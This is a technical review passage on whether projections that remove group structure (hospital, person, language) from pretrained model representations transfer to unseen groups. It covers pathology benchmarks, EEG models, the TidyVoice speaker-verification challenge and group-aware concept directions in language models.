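
A projection is only useful if the representation contains group structure. Representations from current pretrained models for tissue images and brain recordings contain a lot of it. A simple classifier can usually predict which hospital a tissue patch came from, or which person produced a recording, often more accurately than it can predict the diagnosis or mental state. This is strong evidence that group structure is present, but there is much less evidence about how it affects performance on new hospitals and people.

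### Ten pathology models and five centres

De Jong and colleagues tested ten pretrained pathology models on patches from The Cancer Genome Atlas. They chose five cancer types (breast, colon, liver, lung and stomach) and five medical centres. Some centres lacked some cancer types, which left 20 combinations. They took ten slides from each combination and ten patches from each slide, for a total of 2,000 patches.

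Their main measure is the *robustness index*. For each patch, they found the 50 nearest neighbours by cosine distance, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. The index is

R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre)

with both counts summed over all patches. A value above 1 means that cancer type shapes the neighbourhoods more than the centre does. The index ranged from 0.74 for Phikon-v2 to 1.2 for Virchow2, the only model above 1. UNI scored 0.88, and its successor UNI2-h 0.93.

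The highest realistic index for this dataset is about 4, although De Jong and colleagues describe the ideal as an index that grows without limit. Even if a representation grouped patches perfectly by cancer type and carried no information about the centre, about a quarter of each patch's neighbours would share its centre by chance. A representation organised only by centre would score about 0.25. All ten models are near the middle of this range.

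An index near 1 is hard to interpret. Random vectors would score 1, but so would a representation in which each combination of centre and cancer formed its own tight cluster, because every neighbour would then match on both centre and cancer.

Logistic regression probes predicted the centre with 93.2% to 99.3% accuracy across the ten models, but the cancer type with only 69% to 83%. The comparison is not entirely fair, since some patches may not contain enough tissue detail to identify the organ. Virchow2 had the best robustness index, yet a probe still identified its patches' centre 95.7% of the time. This is possible because the index depends on whether the centre dominates the distances between patches, and a probe can use any combination of directions that reveals the centre.

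De Jong and colleagues also looked for signs that the centre affects errors. When a nearest-neighbour classifier got a patch's cancer type wrong, they examined the neighbours that had voted for the wrong answer, and called those from the patch's own centre *same-centre confounders*. They limited this analysis to breast and colon cancer, which all five centres supplied, so one in five of these neighbours would be same-centre confounders if the representation held no information about the centre. Every model exceeded that rate. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest wrong-class neighbours came from the patch's own centre.

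This result shows how strongly the centre organises the representation, but it is weaker evidence that the centre caused the errors. If nearly all of a patch's close neighbours come from its own centre, including those with the right cancer type, the classifier is choosing between cancers within one centre. When logistic regression was used to predict cancer type, Phikon-v2 had the highest accuracy of the ten models. Patches that nearest neighbours misclassified for centre-related reasons were also more likely to be misclassified by logistic regression, but ambiguous patches would probably be hard for both classifiers regardless of centre.

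The cross-validation folds did not hold out centres. Errors caused by same-centre confounders cannot occur at an unseen hospital, because a patch can have such confounders only if its centre supplied some of the training data. Errors at a new hospital would need another cause, such as a stain resembling that of a training centre with an unusual mix of cancers. The study therefore shows that models retain hospital structure, but it does not show that this structure makes them fail at a new hospital.

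De Jong and colleagues call generalisation to unseen centres questionable, partly because the models that predicted cancer type best also tended to predict the centre best. They doubt that anyone can remove the centre's influence afterwards without bias, since patients differ between centres and the directions for centre and biology are unlikely to be perpendicular. A proof by He and colleagues about groups with different mixes of labels supports this concern.

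### PathoROB: 34 centres

Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) extended this work into a benchmark called PathoROB in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*. They tested 20 models on its four datasets, which cover 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that took part, reports that the datasets contain around 100,000 patches in total and that probes identified the hospital with 88% to 98% accuracy.

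PathoROB has its own robustness index, which avoids the ambiguity of the earlier one by ignoring neighbours that match a patch on both biology and centre, or on neither. The rest are of two kinds: those with the same biology from another centre (SO) and those with different biology from the same centre (OS). The index is

R = SO / (SO + OS)

The score runs from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the balance point, so it is not comparable with the earlier ratio. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a later benchmark for prostate cancer, the 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877. Models with more training data tended to score higher (correlation 0.692).

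Averages over datasets hide some very low scores. On Camelyon, a set of lymph-node patches from five hospitals, *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* gives indices from 0.009 to 0.842 for 20 pathology models. It also shows that only 10% to 46% of patches contribute to a model's score, and that different models are scored on different patches. This is because the index here uses only each patch's 11 nearest neighbours, and most of those match the patch on both tumour status and hospital, which makes them uninformative. The first informative neighbour typically appears at about rank 149.

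The alternative it proposes finds each patch's five nearest neighbours with the same biology from other hospitals, and its five nearest with different biology from the same hospital, then compares their average distances. The resulting margin for each patch is positive if the same-biology neighbours are closer and negative if the same-hospital neighbours are closer. The median margin was positive for 13 of the 20 models, but all 20 had some patches for which the hospital mattered at least as much as the tissue. The share of such patches ranged from 9% for GenBio-PathFM to 99% for Hibou-L.

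Nearest-neighbour classifiers predicted tumour status from these representations with a balanced accuracy of 0.93 to 0.99, and the hospital with 0.91 to 1.00. Ranking the models by hospital accuracy gave almost the reverse of their ranking by median margin (a rank correlation of −0.94).

The same study included DINOv2-B, a model trained on natural images, for comparison. The hospital could be predicted from its representations with a balanced accuracy of 0.91, about the same as for the lowest-scoring pathology model, and its median margin was higher than that of 11 of the 20 pathology models. A general image model can evidently pick up hospital differences, and training on pathology slides often seems to make them more prominent relative to tumour status.

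There is also some evidence of harm. BIFOLD describes a classifier that confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital associated with healthy tissue. This kind of error can only happen with a hospital in the classifier's training data. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* found that models with higher median margins lost less accuracy to shortcuts, but the models also differ in many other ways, so the margin itself may not be the reason.

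Kömen and colleagues found that more robust models and corrections applied after training considerably reduced the risk of such errors but did not eliminate it. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* adds that performance still dropped across centres when they combined stain normalisation, which adjusts image colours, with batch correction, which adjusts the representations.

### Fine-tuning away the hospital signature

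In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) trained ten pathology models further, using one recipe that needs no labels, instead of correcting their finished representations. They work at Waiv, a company that has released two of the resulting models. The average PathoROB index rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and every model improved. Phikon-v2 rose from 0.47 to 0.81, while the older Phikon rose only from 0.48 to 0.63.

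The Camelyon results are the most relevant, because the fine-tuning data included none of its five hospitals. The index there rose from 0.52 to 0.81 on average over the ten models, from 0.02 to 0.70 for Phikon-v2, and from 0.01 to 0.24 for Phikon. As far as published lists of pretraining data show, at least nine of the ten models had not been pretrained on Camelyon either. What the models learned from other hospitals therefore carried over to unseen ones, at least in how they arrange patches.

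Filiot and colleagues also grouped the Phikon-v2 representations into clusters and measured how well these matched the hospital and tumour labels, using a score that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. After fine-tuning, agreement with the hospital fell from 0.46 to 0.01, and agreement with tumour status rose from 0.00 to 0.67. Before fine-tuning, the three hospitals that share a scanner formed a single cloud and the other two each formed their own, so the scanner may explain much of the hospital signature.

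Fine-tuning did not seem to remove much useful information. Filiot and colleagues ran three other benchmarks:

- On HEST, which tests predictions of gene activity from tissue images, the average correlation rose from 0.398 to 0.411.
- On 63 tasks from Patho-Bench, which use whole slides, the average score rose from 54.9 to 56.6.
- On THUNDER, a set of patch-level tasks, eight of the ten models improved, one stayed level and one got slightly worse.

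However, Filiot and colleagues do not report whether accuracy at unseen hospitals rose. They acknowledge that the robustness index "does not directly measure downstream robustness under domain shift", and none of their other results compares familiar hospitals with held-out ones. They could have tested this with leave-one-hospital-out runs on Camelyon before and after fine-tuning. An improvement seems plausible because the fine-tuned representations separate tumour from normal tissue much better. But Galstyan and colleagues found no correlation between how distinguishable these hospitals were and the error at unseen ones, so a better index does not guarantee higher accuracy there.

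The study also gives some evidence that group differences are mostly simple offsets. Filiot and colleagues used PLISM, a dataset in which the same tissue is stained in 13 ways and imaged on seven scanners. For H-Optimus-0, one of the ten models, they plotted the representations of 225 patches separately for each scanner, keeping the stain fixed. The clouds of points had similar shapes and seemed to differ mainly by a shift, as the additive model predicts.

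Filiot and colleagues nonetheless argue that correcting the finished representation is not enough. Their evidence is a retrieval test on SCORPION, a dataset of 480 tissue samples, each imaged on five scanners. The task is to match a patch from one scanner to the same patch from the others, among very similar alternatives. Fine-tuning H-Optimus-0 raised the mean average precision at its final layer from 0.91 to 0.99. The fine-tuned model also reached any given precision about eight layers earlier than the original.

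This shows that fine-tuning works well and changes the network deeply, but it doesn't show that a simpler correction would fail. One way to test that is to subtract each scanner's mean from the original representations and repeat the retrieval test. If the shift is close to an offset, this might recover a good part of the gain.

### Personal signatures in brain recordings

In brain recordings, the groups are usually people. Lin and colleagues applied LEACE to LaBraM, CBraMod and REVE, three models of electrical brain activity (EEG). Each model turns five seconds of recording into a vector of 200 or 512 entries.

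Lin and colleagues measured how much of the variation between these vectors goes with the person. The person's share of the variance is

Σ n_p ‖m_p − m‖² / Σ ‖h_i − m‖²

where n_p is the number of windows from person p, m_p is that person's mean representation, m is the overall mean, and the second sum runs over all windows. The difference m_p − m is simply a group offset, so the formula gives the share of all variation that the offsets account for. The same calculation with classes in place of people gives the label's share. The ranges in the table cover the three models.

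| Dataset | Label | People | Person's share | Label's share | Person's share for random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEGMAT | Rest or mental arithmetic | 36 | 27–30% | 1.1–1.8% | 2.0% |
| SleepDep | Rested or sleep-deprived | 36 | 31–39% | 0.5–2.2% | 0.8% |
| ADFTD | Alzheimer's disease or healthy | 65 | 46–59% | 4.6–6.6% | 0.7% |
| Stress | High or low chronic stress | 14 | 18–21% | 1.4–2.9% | 0.3% |

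The person's share was 13 to 89 times as large as for random vectors. The raw shares are easier to compare than these ratios, because much of the range comes from the random-vector baseline. That baseline is about (S − 1)/(N − 1) for S people and N windows, so it is smaller in datasets with more windows per person.

The baseline also treats all windows as independent, but windows from one recording share electrode placement and level of alertness. ADFTD has only one recording per person, so any difference between sessions counts as a difference between people.

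Fine-tuning on each task increased the person's share in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, by 10 to 63 percentage points. The largest rise was for CBraMod on the stress data, from 18% to 81%. The label's share rose by 0.6 to 8.4 points on EEGMAT and ADFTD, where the label has an established EEG marker common to different people. On the other two datasets, it changed by between −1.9 and +0.8 points.

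Some of the rise in the person's share may be an artefact. In a related analysis, Lin and colleagues pooled the test windows of five networks, each fine-tuned on a different fold. Each person is in only one network's test set, so if they pooled windows this way here, differences between networks would count as differences between people.

Results were not reliably worse when the person's share was larger. For REVE on ADFTD, that share rose by 34 points while balanced accuracy on held-out people rose from 0.762 to 0.796. But fine-tuning improved accuracy on held-out people in only three of the 12 combinations.

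Lin and colleagues traced part of the personal signature to the smooth background of the signal's frequency spectrum, on which brain rhythms appear as peaks. This background gets weaker at higher frequencies, and its shape differs between people and stays fairly stable over time. Removing it from the recordings lowered how accurately a probe identified people by 9 to 19 points for LaBraM and CBraMod. But a probe on LaBraM could still identify the person in about 69% of EEGMAT windows, and accuracy on REVE barely changed, so personal signatures evidently have several sources, as hospital signatures do.

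### What happens when identity is erased

The next table shows how accurately probes identified the person before and after Lin and colleagues applied LEACE. All numbers are percentages.

| Dataset | Linear probe before | Linear probe after | Chance | Nonlinear probe after: LaBraM, CBraMod, REVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEGMAT | 71–99 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 1.6, 2.5, 3.3 |
| SleepDep | 73–97 | 0.1–1.1 | 2.8 | 4.3, 5.5, 56.4 |
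| ADFTD | 91–99 | 0.3–0.6 | 1.5 | 1.5, 1.4, 11.5 |
| Stress | 59–98 | 4.0–5.3 | about 6 | 6.9, 5.2, 40.0 |

A small neural network could identify the person from REVE's representations in more than half of the SleepDep windows. REVE kept more information about identity than the other two models, but it also differs from them in training data, architecture and training method, so we can't tell from this comparison why it kept more.

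Lin and colleagues then tested whether erasing identity made the label easier to decode in new people. On EEGMAT, erasure raised balanced accuracy by 12.0 points for LaBraM, 6.0 for CBraMod and 7.4 for REVE. All three models had scored below a simple classifier using hand-crafted features (0.847) before erasure, but LaBraM reached 0.875 afterward.

How to interpret this gain depends on whether the eraser was fitted with the test people's data. Lin and colleagues do not say, but their description suggests that it was. They fit LEACE with identity labels for all k people in a dataset, delete k − 1 directions, and then run the label probe on the erased representations. They do not mention refitting LEACE for each fold.

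In the first table column after erasure, the linear probe is below chance in all 12 combinations. Johansson showed how this happens when the probe's test samples were part of the data used to fit a projection. The test people's data were probably included in the fit here, because an accuracy of 0.0% for all three models on EEGMAT would otherwise be very surprising. The same artefact could also have lowered the nonlinear probe's scores, so the small values for LaBraM and CBraMod do not prove that little identity was left.

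If so, the gain reflects adaptation. Every person in EEGMAT contributed three minutes of rest and one minute of arithmetic. After erasure, each person's average equals the overall average, so wherever the averages of their rest and arithmetic recordings differ, the two lie on opposite sides of it. The classifier can then benefit from a comparison between a test person's two recordings. A new user who supplied a single recording would get no such benefit, because centring that recording would remove the effect of the mental state along with the personal offset.

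This is still useful evidence, because the edit works much like recentring each new person's data, and it improved accuracy. Personal offsets therefore seem to cause some of the errors on new people in this task. If Lin and colleagues had fitted the eraser only on the training people in each fold, the same gain would support the stronger claim that erasing directions learned from about 29 people also removes harmful structure from other people's data.

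The size of the gain is uncertain. EEGMAT has only 72 recordings, so a gain of 6 to 12 points corresponds to about four to nine recordings. LaBraM's gain had a standard deviation of 7.4 points over three repetitions. Lin and colleagues report no control that deletes 35 random directions, so part of the gain could come from giving the classifier fewer dimensions to overfit.

Erasure also helped on three other datasets with an established marker, by 4 to 27 points. All 12 results with a marker (three models on four datasets) are positive, and Lin and colleagues report p = 0.00024. But the three models share each dataset's participants, so the 12 results are not independent. The same test gives p = 0.06 when each dataset counts once.

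The results were worse without an established marker. On two outside datasets, the six changes ranged from −18.4 to +4.6 points, and five were negative. On SleepDep, where accuracy started near chance, the gains were 1.9 points for LaBraM, 0.9 for CBraMod and 7.4 for REVE.

Class-dependent group structure helps explain the difference. Lin and colleagues computed the direction from one class mean to the other for each person, then compared these directions between people. The average cosine was 0.07 to 0.15 on EEGMAT and about zero on SleepDep. Even an average as low as 0.15 would result if each person's direction had a cosine of about 0.39 with a common one. SleepDep seems to have hardly any shared direction, so even perfectly correcting the offsets would leave a classifier with little that transfers from one person to another.

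### When each person has only one label

Lin and colleagues do not report the change in label accuracy for ADFTD or the stress data, because the test is meaningless when a person's label never changes. In ADFTD, each person either has Alzheimer's disease or is a healthy control. Each class's average representation is a weighted average of its members' means. Since LEACE makes every person's mean equal, the two class averages also become equal, and no linear classifier can recover the diagnosis from the data used to fit LEACE.

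Accuracy would therefore drop whether the model had found a real sign of disease or had only learned to recognise individuals.

Erasing within each class, as TC-LEACE does, doesn't solve the problem. ADFTD has 36 patients and 29 controls, so differences between people's means within the classes span up to 35 + 28 = 63 directions, one fewer than the 64 that separate all 65 people. Deleting those 63 puts every patient's mean at one point and every control's mean at another, so the classes would look perfectly separate. The same would happen with a random split of the 65 people into two classes, because the representations have at least 200 dimensions.

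Testing on new people is more informative. Li and colleagues point out that a classifier relying on identity has no basis for classifying a new person, since it has not learned that person's label. They add that results on unseen people often exceed chance, so models must capture something that people share. On ADFTD, classifiers using the three unmodified representations had balanced accuracies of 0.75 to 0.81 on held-out people.

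Even this doesn't prove that the models detect the disease. Patients in this sample could differ from controls in some stable trait unrelated to the disease. For states that change, such as sleepiness, Lin and colleagues recommend recording each person in both states. For a diagnosis like dementia, no recording schedule can separate the label from the person, so they recommend checking against independent physiological evidence.

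### The stress dataset

The stress data show how much a personal signature can inflate a result. The dataset has 70 recordings from 17 people, who also completed a questionnaire about their stress. An earlier evaluation reported a balanced accuracy of 0.90 for a pretrained model, with the same people in both the training and test data. When Lin and colleagues tested on people who were not in the training data, the three pretrained models scored 0.43 to 0.50, where chance is 0.50.

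A classifier could do well on the first split just by recognising individuals, because 14 of the 17 people had the same label in all their recordings. Probes correctly identified the person in 59% to 98% of windows, depending on the model, so the representations contain enough information to do this.

The gap of 40 points or more somewhat overstates the effect of the split. The 0.90 was the best of four random splits, and the worst gave 0.67. Lin and colleagues used each model's standard fine-tuning settings instead of tuning them for this dataset. Even so, five other methods, including four networks trained from scratch, also scored near chance, at 0.48 to 0.55.

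Lin and colleagues found no detectable trace of the stress label in any of the three models' representations, before or after fine-tuning. With only 17 people, they could have missed a weak signal. But so far there is no sign that the models had learned anything about stress that could fail to transfer, so there is no reason to think a better projection could close this gap.

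## Does a projection fitted on some languages work on others?

A bilingual person can be recorded in both languages, which makes it possible to see how the representation changes when the group changes but the speaker stays the same. This test is impossible with many diagnoses. For example, a person with dementia can't be recorded without the condition.

The task is *speaker verification*, in which a system decides whether two recordings come from the same person. The system turns each recording into a vector and accepts the pair if the vectors' similarity, usually cosine similarity, exceeds a threshold. A higher threshold accepts fewer impostor pairs (different speakers) but rejects more genuine pairs (the same speaker). An *equal error rate* (EER) of 2% means that, at some threshold, the system rejects 2% of genuine pairs and accepts 2% of impostor pairs.

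Language and recording channel (the microphone, the phone line, the room) are nuisances because they change how similar two recordings seem without changing who is speaking. *Rethinking Session Variability* (Heo, Nam and colleagues, 2023) describes how similar recording conditions can make different speakers seem alike.

### From channel projections to i-vectors

Speech researchers first used nuisance attribute projection (NAP) in the mid-2000s, to remove channel effects. The main alternatives modelled these effects instead of removing them. McLaren, Vogt and colleagues (2007) found in *A comparison of session variability compensation techniques for SVM-based speaker recognition* that NAP and one such alternative both reduced the effect of differences between recording sessions.

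*Joint factor analysis*, a more ambitious model, described each recording by a very long vector of average sound features and split that vector into a part common to everyone, a speaker part, a channel part and a remainder. A system could then ignore the channel part, but Najim Dehak found that this part also helped to tell speakers apart.

Dehak, Kenny and colleagues (2009) therefore gave up on separate speaker and channel spaces and used a single one. The model is

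M = m + Tw

where M is the long vector for a recording, m is the average over everyone, the columns of T are the main directions of variation from any source, and w is a short vector of coordinates, later called the *i-vector*. An i-vector contains both speaker and channel information, and a later step uses speaker labels to suppress the channel. In *Front-End Factor Analysis for Speaker Verification* (Dehak, 2011), the best results came from combining two such steps. One was *linear discriminant analysis* (LDA), which keeps the directions where speakers differ most compared with the variation within each speaker. The other gives less weight to directions in which recordings of the same speaker vary.

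Neural networks have since replaced i-vectors, but the overlap that Dehak found is still a problem for projections. If speaker and channel information share directions, deleting the channel's directions also deletes some of the speaker information.

### Deleting gender, language or dataset directions

In *Analyzing speaker verification embedding extractors and back-ends under language and channel mismatch*, Silnova, Stafylakis and colleagues (2022) compared the effects of removing different directions from the same neural representations. The test data came from a 2021 evaluation by NIST, the US standards institute, and included pairs of recordings in different languages. They used NAP to remove directions for gender, language or source dataset, and also tried removing the two directions of greatest overall variation. The table gives the EER before and after they fine-tuned the network on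 ten-second segments.

| Directions removed | EER before fine-tuning | EER after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.16% | 10.02% |
| Two of greatest variation | 10.07% | 9.94% |
| Gender | 9.71% | 8.51% |
| Language | 9.90% | 9.48% |
| Dataset | 10.12% | 9.58% |

Removing gender helped most, although language was one of the known mismatches and gender was not. The test never paired a man with a woman, so gender could not help reject impostors and removing it did no harm. If the test had included such pairs, the result might have been the opposite. Silnova and colleagues have no clear explanation for why the gain from removing gender grew so much after fine-tuning.

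Using language information worked better than deleting it. These systems scored pairs of recordings with *probabilistic linear discriminant analysis* (PLDA), which models variation between and within speakers and estimates how likely the two are to come from the same speaker. Replacing the single PLDA model with a weighted mixture of three, one each for English, Cantonese and Mandarin, lowered the EER of the original network from 10.16% to 8.76%. Deleting language directions lowered it only to 9.90%.

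Most of the test recordings were in those three languages, so the study says little about languages that the projection has never seen.

### The TidyVoice experiment

The TidyVoice 2026 challenge was designed to test systems on new languages. Its data come from Common Voice, a collection of recordings of volunteers reading sentences aloud. The *TidyVoice 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Farhadipour, Marquenie and colleagues, 2026) lists 3,666 training speakers and 808 development speakers, who together cover 40 languages. It also lists about 2,200 new speakers for the final evaluation. Entrants did not know the language of any evaluation recording.

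Hosseini-Kivanani's entry started from the organisers' baseline network and deleted k = 30 directions using NAP fitted on the development speakers. It then adjusted each score by comparing both recordings with 500 training speakers, a step called *AS-Norm*.

Hosseini-Kivanani suggests that k = 50 did slightly worse than k = 30 because the extra directions overlap more with speaker information, much as the channel factors did.

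The next table compares the entry with others on three lists of pairs. A dash means that no figure is available.

| System | Development | Mixed list | Unseen languages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official baseline | 3.07% | 9.06% | 11.60% |
| AS-Norm | 2.70% | 8.92% | – |
| NAP and AS-Norm | 2.18% | 8.40% | 12.15% |
| Centring, NAP, LDA and AS-Norm | – | 9.73% | – |
| PLDA | – | 14.44% | – |

Compared with AS-Norm alone, NAP reduced the EER by 19% on the development data but by only 6% on the mixed evaluation list. This suggests that the projection transfers only partly, because the development languages did not cover every direction in which languages differ.

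But the gain is 0.52 percentage points in both cases. The relative gains differ because the evaluation started from a much higher error. A projection that transferred perfectly could produce the same pattern if most of the extra errors had nothing to do with language offsets.

On the development data, NAP also raised the detection cost, the challenge's second measure, from 0.64 to 0.73, where lower is better. This measure assumes that only 1% of pairs are genuine, so it penalises false acceptances heavily. The gain at the equal-error threshold therefore did not extend to the stricter thresholds that a security system might use.

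The more elaborate alternatives did worse. Adding LDA to NAP raised the error on the mixed list, and PLDA without NAP raised it much further. Hosseini-Kivanani's adversarially trained network did worse than the baseline on the development data and has no evaluation score.

### Which languages were new?

The evaluation plan describes the mixed list both as pairs that combine a familiar language with an unseen one and as pairs from all the evaluation languages. The second description must be correct, because the organisers' breakdown of the results includes pairs in a single language.

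Mozilla Data Collective's *TidyVoiceX2_ASV* (2026) lists 62 evaluation languages, and 25 of them are also among the 40 training languages in Mozilla Data Collective's *TidyVoiceX_ASV* (2025). These 25 account for about 45% of the evaluation recordings, and English alone accounts for 24%. The 6% gain is therefore weaker evidence about unseen languages than it seems.

On the other list, which contains only unseen languages, the entry with NAP scored 12.15%, worse than the official baseline's 11.60%. Either NAP or AS-Norm could be responsible. AS-Norm compares recordings with speakers of the 40 training languages, who may be poor references for a new language. Its benefit had already shrunk from 0.27 points on the development data to about 0.14 on the mixed list. Hosseini-Kivanani doesn't report a score for AS-Norm without NAP on the unseen languages, which would settle the question.

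The entry with these scores is 28th of 42 in the official results of the TidyVoice 2026 Challenge, although Hosseini-Kivanani describes the entry as ranking at the top of the leaderboard. The winning team had an EER of 1.39% on the mixed list and 1.95% on the unseen languages, so neither wrong speaker labels nor recordings too difficult for any system can explain an error of 12%.

### Does a leftover language offset fit the errors?

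The organisers also split the results by whether the speakers in each pair used the same language, so readers can check whether the errors look like those an offset would cause.

| Genuine pairs | Impostor pairs | Baseline, development | NAP and AS-Norm, mixed list | NAP and AS-Norm, unseen only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different languages | Different languages | 1.79% | 7.08% | 8.44% |
| Different languages | Same language | 5.19% | 8.93% | 12.89% |
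| Same language | Different languages | 0.88% | 6.77% | 9.23% |
| Same language | Same language | 2.97% | 8.63% | 13.33% |

The baseline behaves as expected if there is an offset. When a speaker switches language, the representations of the two recordings move apart and the system is more likely to reject a genuine pair. Against impostors who share a language, the switch raises the equal error rate (EER) from 2.97% to 5.19%.

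On the unseen languages, the system with NAP shows no such penalty. Its EER is 12.89% when genuine speakers switch language and 13.33% when they don't. The error is highest when nobody switches. Both recordings then carry the same language offset, which largely cancels when the system compares them. The offset could still cause some errors, because languages with large offsets might have higher similarities throughout and need a different threshold, but it is unlikely to be the main cause of a 13% error.

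Impostors who use different languages remain about four points easier to reject, so the representation still separates speakers of different languages. Perhaps the populations differ in accent or equipment, while each person's voice shifts little between languages after the projection. This breakdown isn't available for the evaluation data without NAP, so we can't tell whether NAP removed a penalty for switching languages or the penalty was already small.

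The network is a more likely cause. *TidyVoice* (Farhadipour, Marquenie and colleagues, 2026), the paper that introduced the dataset, reports results for a similar network before and after fine-tuning on the challenge's training speakers. The EER on the multilingual TidyVoice test fell from 4.10% to 3.07%, but on conversational English it rose from 2.81% to 5.15%. Fine-tuning on a few thousand people reading aloud had apparently made the network worse at recognising voices outside that data, even in a familiar language. The evaluation may also have been harder because its lists contain no pairs of a man and a woman, which are usually easy to reject. The dataset paper mentions no such rule for the development pairs.

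### What other entrants found

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Invariant Multilingual Speaker Verification for the TidyVoice 2026 Challenge*, used a much larger network, pretrained on speech in 143 languages. They added an adversarial language classifier, as in DANN, but with a weight dozens of times smaller than Hosseini-Kivanani's. Adding the classifier lowered the development EER only from 0.950% to 0.937%. Hosseini-Kivanani's stronger adversary damaged the smaller network, but the two networks differ too much to attribute the different results to the weight alone.

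Two of Li and colleagues' systems show the same split between familiar and new languages. The adversarial system, fine-tuned only on TidyVoice, had an EER of 2.96% on the mixed list and 5.02% on the unseen languages. A system without the adversary, fine-tuned on TidyVoice plus several large public collections, was slightly worse on the mixed list (3.06%) but clearly better on the unseen languages (4.34%). Li and colleagues credit the broader fine-tuning data, and note that these data may include some of the "unseen" languages. The adversary could also have contributed to the difference, since they did not test its effect on the evaluation lists separately.

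Teams on the leaderboard differed widely in how much accuracy they lost on unseen languages. One team's EER rose from 3.64% on the mixed list to 9.16% on the unseen languages, another's rose only from 2.74% to 2.86%, and two teams did better on the unseen languages.

### New languages or new speakers?

The evaluation changed both the speakers and the languages. The 19% gain is for the 808 people whose recordings determined the projection and k, so some of it probably comes from directions that help only with these speakers.

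The effect can be large. Suppose each of the 808 speakers contributes one difference between languages, and these differences point in random directions. The best 30 of the representation's 256 directions would still capture about 24% of the squared length of those differences, but only 12% for a new speaker's difference. The projection would look twice as effective on the speakers used to fit it as on new speakers, even though it captured nothing about language.

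Real shifts vary a lot from person to person, but they are not completely random. In *Disentangling Speaker and Language Effects in Cross-Lingual Speaker Verification for Iberian Languages*, Buitrago and Hernando (2026) measured these shifts in people recorded in both Spanish and another language. For each person, they subtracted the average Spanish representation from the average representation in the other language, then compared the directions of these shifts between people.

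| Spanish and | Speakers | Average length of shift | Average cosine between speakers' shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan | 300 | 0.516 | 0.258 |
| Basque | 64 | 0.538 | 0.248 |
| Galician | 21 | 0.425 | 0.026 |
| Portuguese | 40 | 0.785 | 0.421 |

If all the shifts have the same length, as they do after NAP's scaling step, the average cosine is roughly the share of squared length that speakers have in common. This share is about 42% for Portuguese, a quarter for Catalan and Basque, and almost nothing for Galician. The rest is specific to each speaker or comes from noise and microphone changes between recordings. A projection learned from other speakers can reliably target only the common part. These figures come from a different network, so the shares in the TidyVoice baseline may differ.

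Buitrago and Hernando also tested how much of the apparent language effect comes from using different speakers. They trained a network on one language, added data from a second, and divided the resulting gain by the gain from adding the same amount of data in the first language. If language made no difference, every ratio would be 1. With the usual test sets, which have different speakers in each language, the typical deviation from 1 was 0.80 for Spanish and Catalan. It fell to 0.58 when the same bilingual speakers were used in both languages. It also fell for Galician (0.51 to 0.31) and Portuguese (2.15 to 1.47), but rose slightly for Basque (1.41 to 1.55). Different speakers account for part of the effect in three of the four pairs, but a substantial language effect remains.

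The size of the shift does not explain that effect well. The Catalan and Basque shifts are almost equally long and equally consistent, yet the deviation for Basque is more than twice as large. *Quantifying Cross-Lingual Transfer in Paralinguistic Speech Tasks* (Buitrago, Pareras and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study with the same type of network, found greater distances between language averages in two pairs of languages that harmed each other than in two pairs that helped each other. Four pairs are too few to establish a pattern, however. The task also matters. Across 44 languages, adding data from another language improved speaker verification in only 9% of cases, but improved gender recognition in nearly all.

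Changing speakers and languages one at a time would separate the two causes for NAP. A researcher could fit the projection and choose k on half the development speakers, then compare its benefit on those speakers and on the other half. The languages stay the same, so any loss comes from the change of speakers. To isolate the effect of language, the researcher could compare the projection's benefit on familiar-language and unseen-language recordings from the same evaluation speakers. Many speakers should have recordings of both kinds, since 1,560 of the 2,183 evaluation speakers recorded some English.

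A further test would be to fit a second projection on half the evaluation speakers, in the unseen languages, and apply it to the other half. Both projections should use the same number of fitting speakers and delete the same number of directions, and AS-Norm should be the same for both or left out of both. If the second projection gives a clearly lower EER, the original missed language directions that matter. If the two perform about equally, more training languages are unlikely to improve the projection much, and changing the network is more likely to help. The organisers have published the official pairs, with recordings sorted by speaker and language, so anyone can now run these tests.

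## Do concept directions in language models carry over to unseen groups?

Each layer of a language model computes a vector for every token (a word or part of one) in a text. These vectors, called *activations*, are representations, like the vectors that other models compute for tissue patches or voices. Researchers use activations to measure concepts, such as whether a text is toxic or a statement is true. They usually take the activation of the last token and look for a single direction along which texts with the concept differ from texts without it. Texts can be grouped by the people they are about, the style of the prompt, or the dataset a question comes from.

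### How one direction absorbs group differences

As with tumour patches, researchers usually find a toxicity direction by subtracting the average representation of harmless texts from that of toxic texts, or by fitting a logistic regression.

Neither method accounts for groups, which causes problems when group membership is correlated with the label. For example, toxicity detectors often flag harmless texts that mention minority groups, because those groups are often the targets of online hate (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022, *TOXIGEN*).

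The additive model shows how this happens. Suppose that 95% of the toxic texts are about group A and 95% of the harmless ones are about group B. The difference of means is then

2s + 0.9(b_A − b_B)

where s is the label signal and b_A and b_B are the group offsets. The concept direction has absorbed 90% of the difference between the groups. If each group made up the same share of the toxic texts as of the harmless ones, the second term would be zero.

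### How CARE splits a concept direction

CARE, short for Context-Aided Representation Extraction, is the method of Karlekar and colleagues. It fits one shared direction w_0 and one *residual* direction r_g for each group. The score of an activation h from group g is

c = w_0·h + r_g·h + b

where b is a constant common to all groups. Every direction has length one, and each residual is perpendicular to the shared direction. Without that requirement, a residual could simply duplicate part of the shared direction.

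Training fits all the directions together, using up to three terms:

- The *joint loss* measures how badly the full score c predicts the label. CARE averages it within each group first, so small groups count as much as large ones.
- An optional second loss measures how badly r_g·h predicts the label by itself, which keeps the residuals informative.
- An optional invariance penalty discourages a shared score, w_0·h, that works better in some groups than in others.

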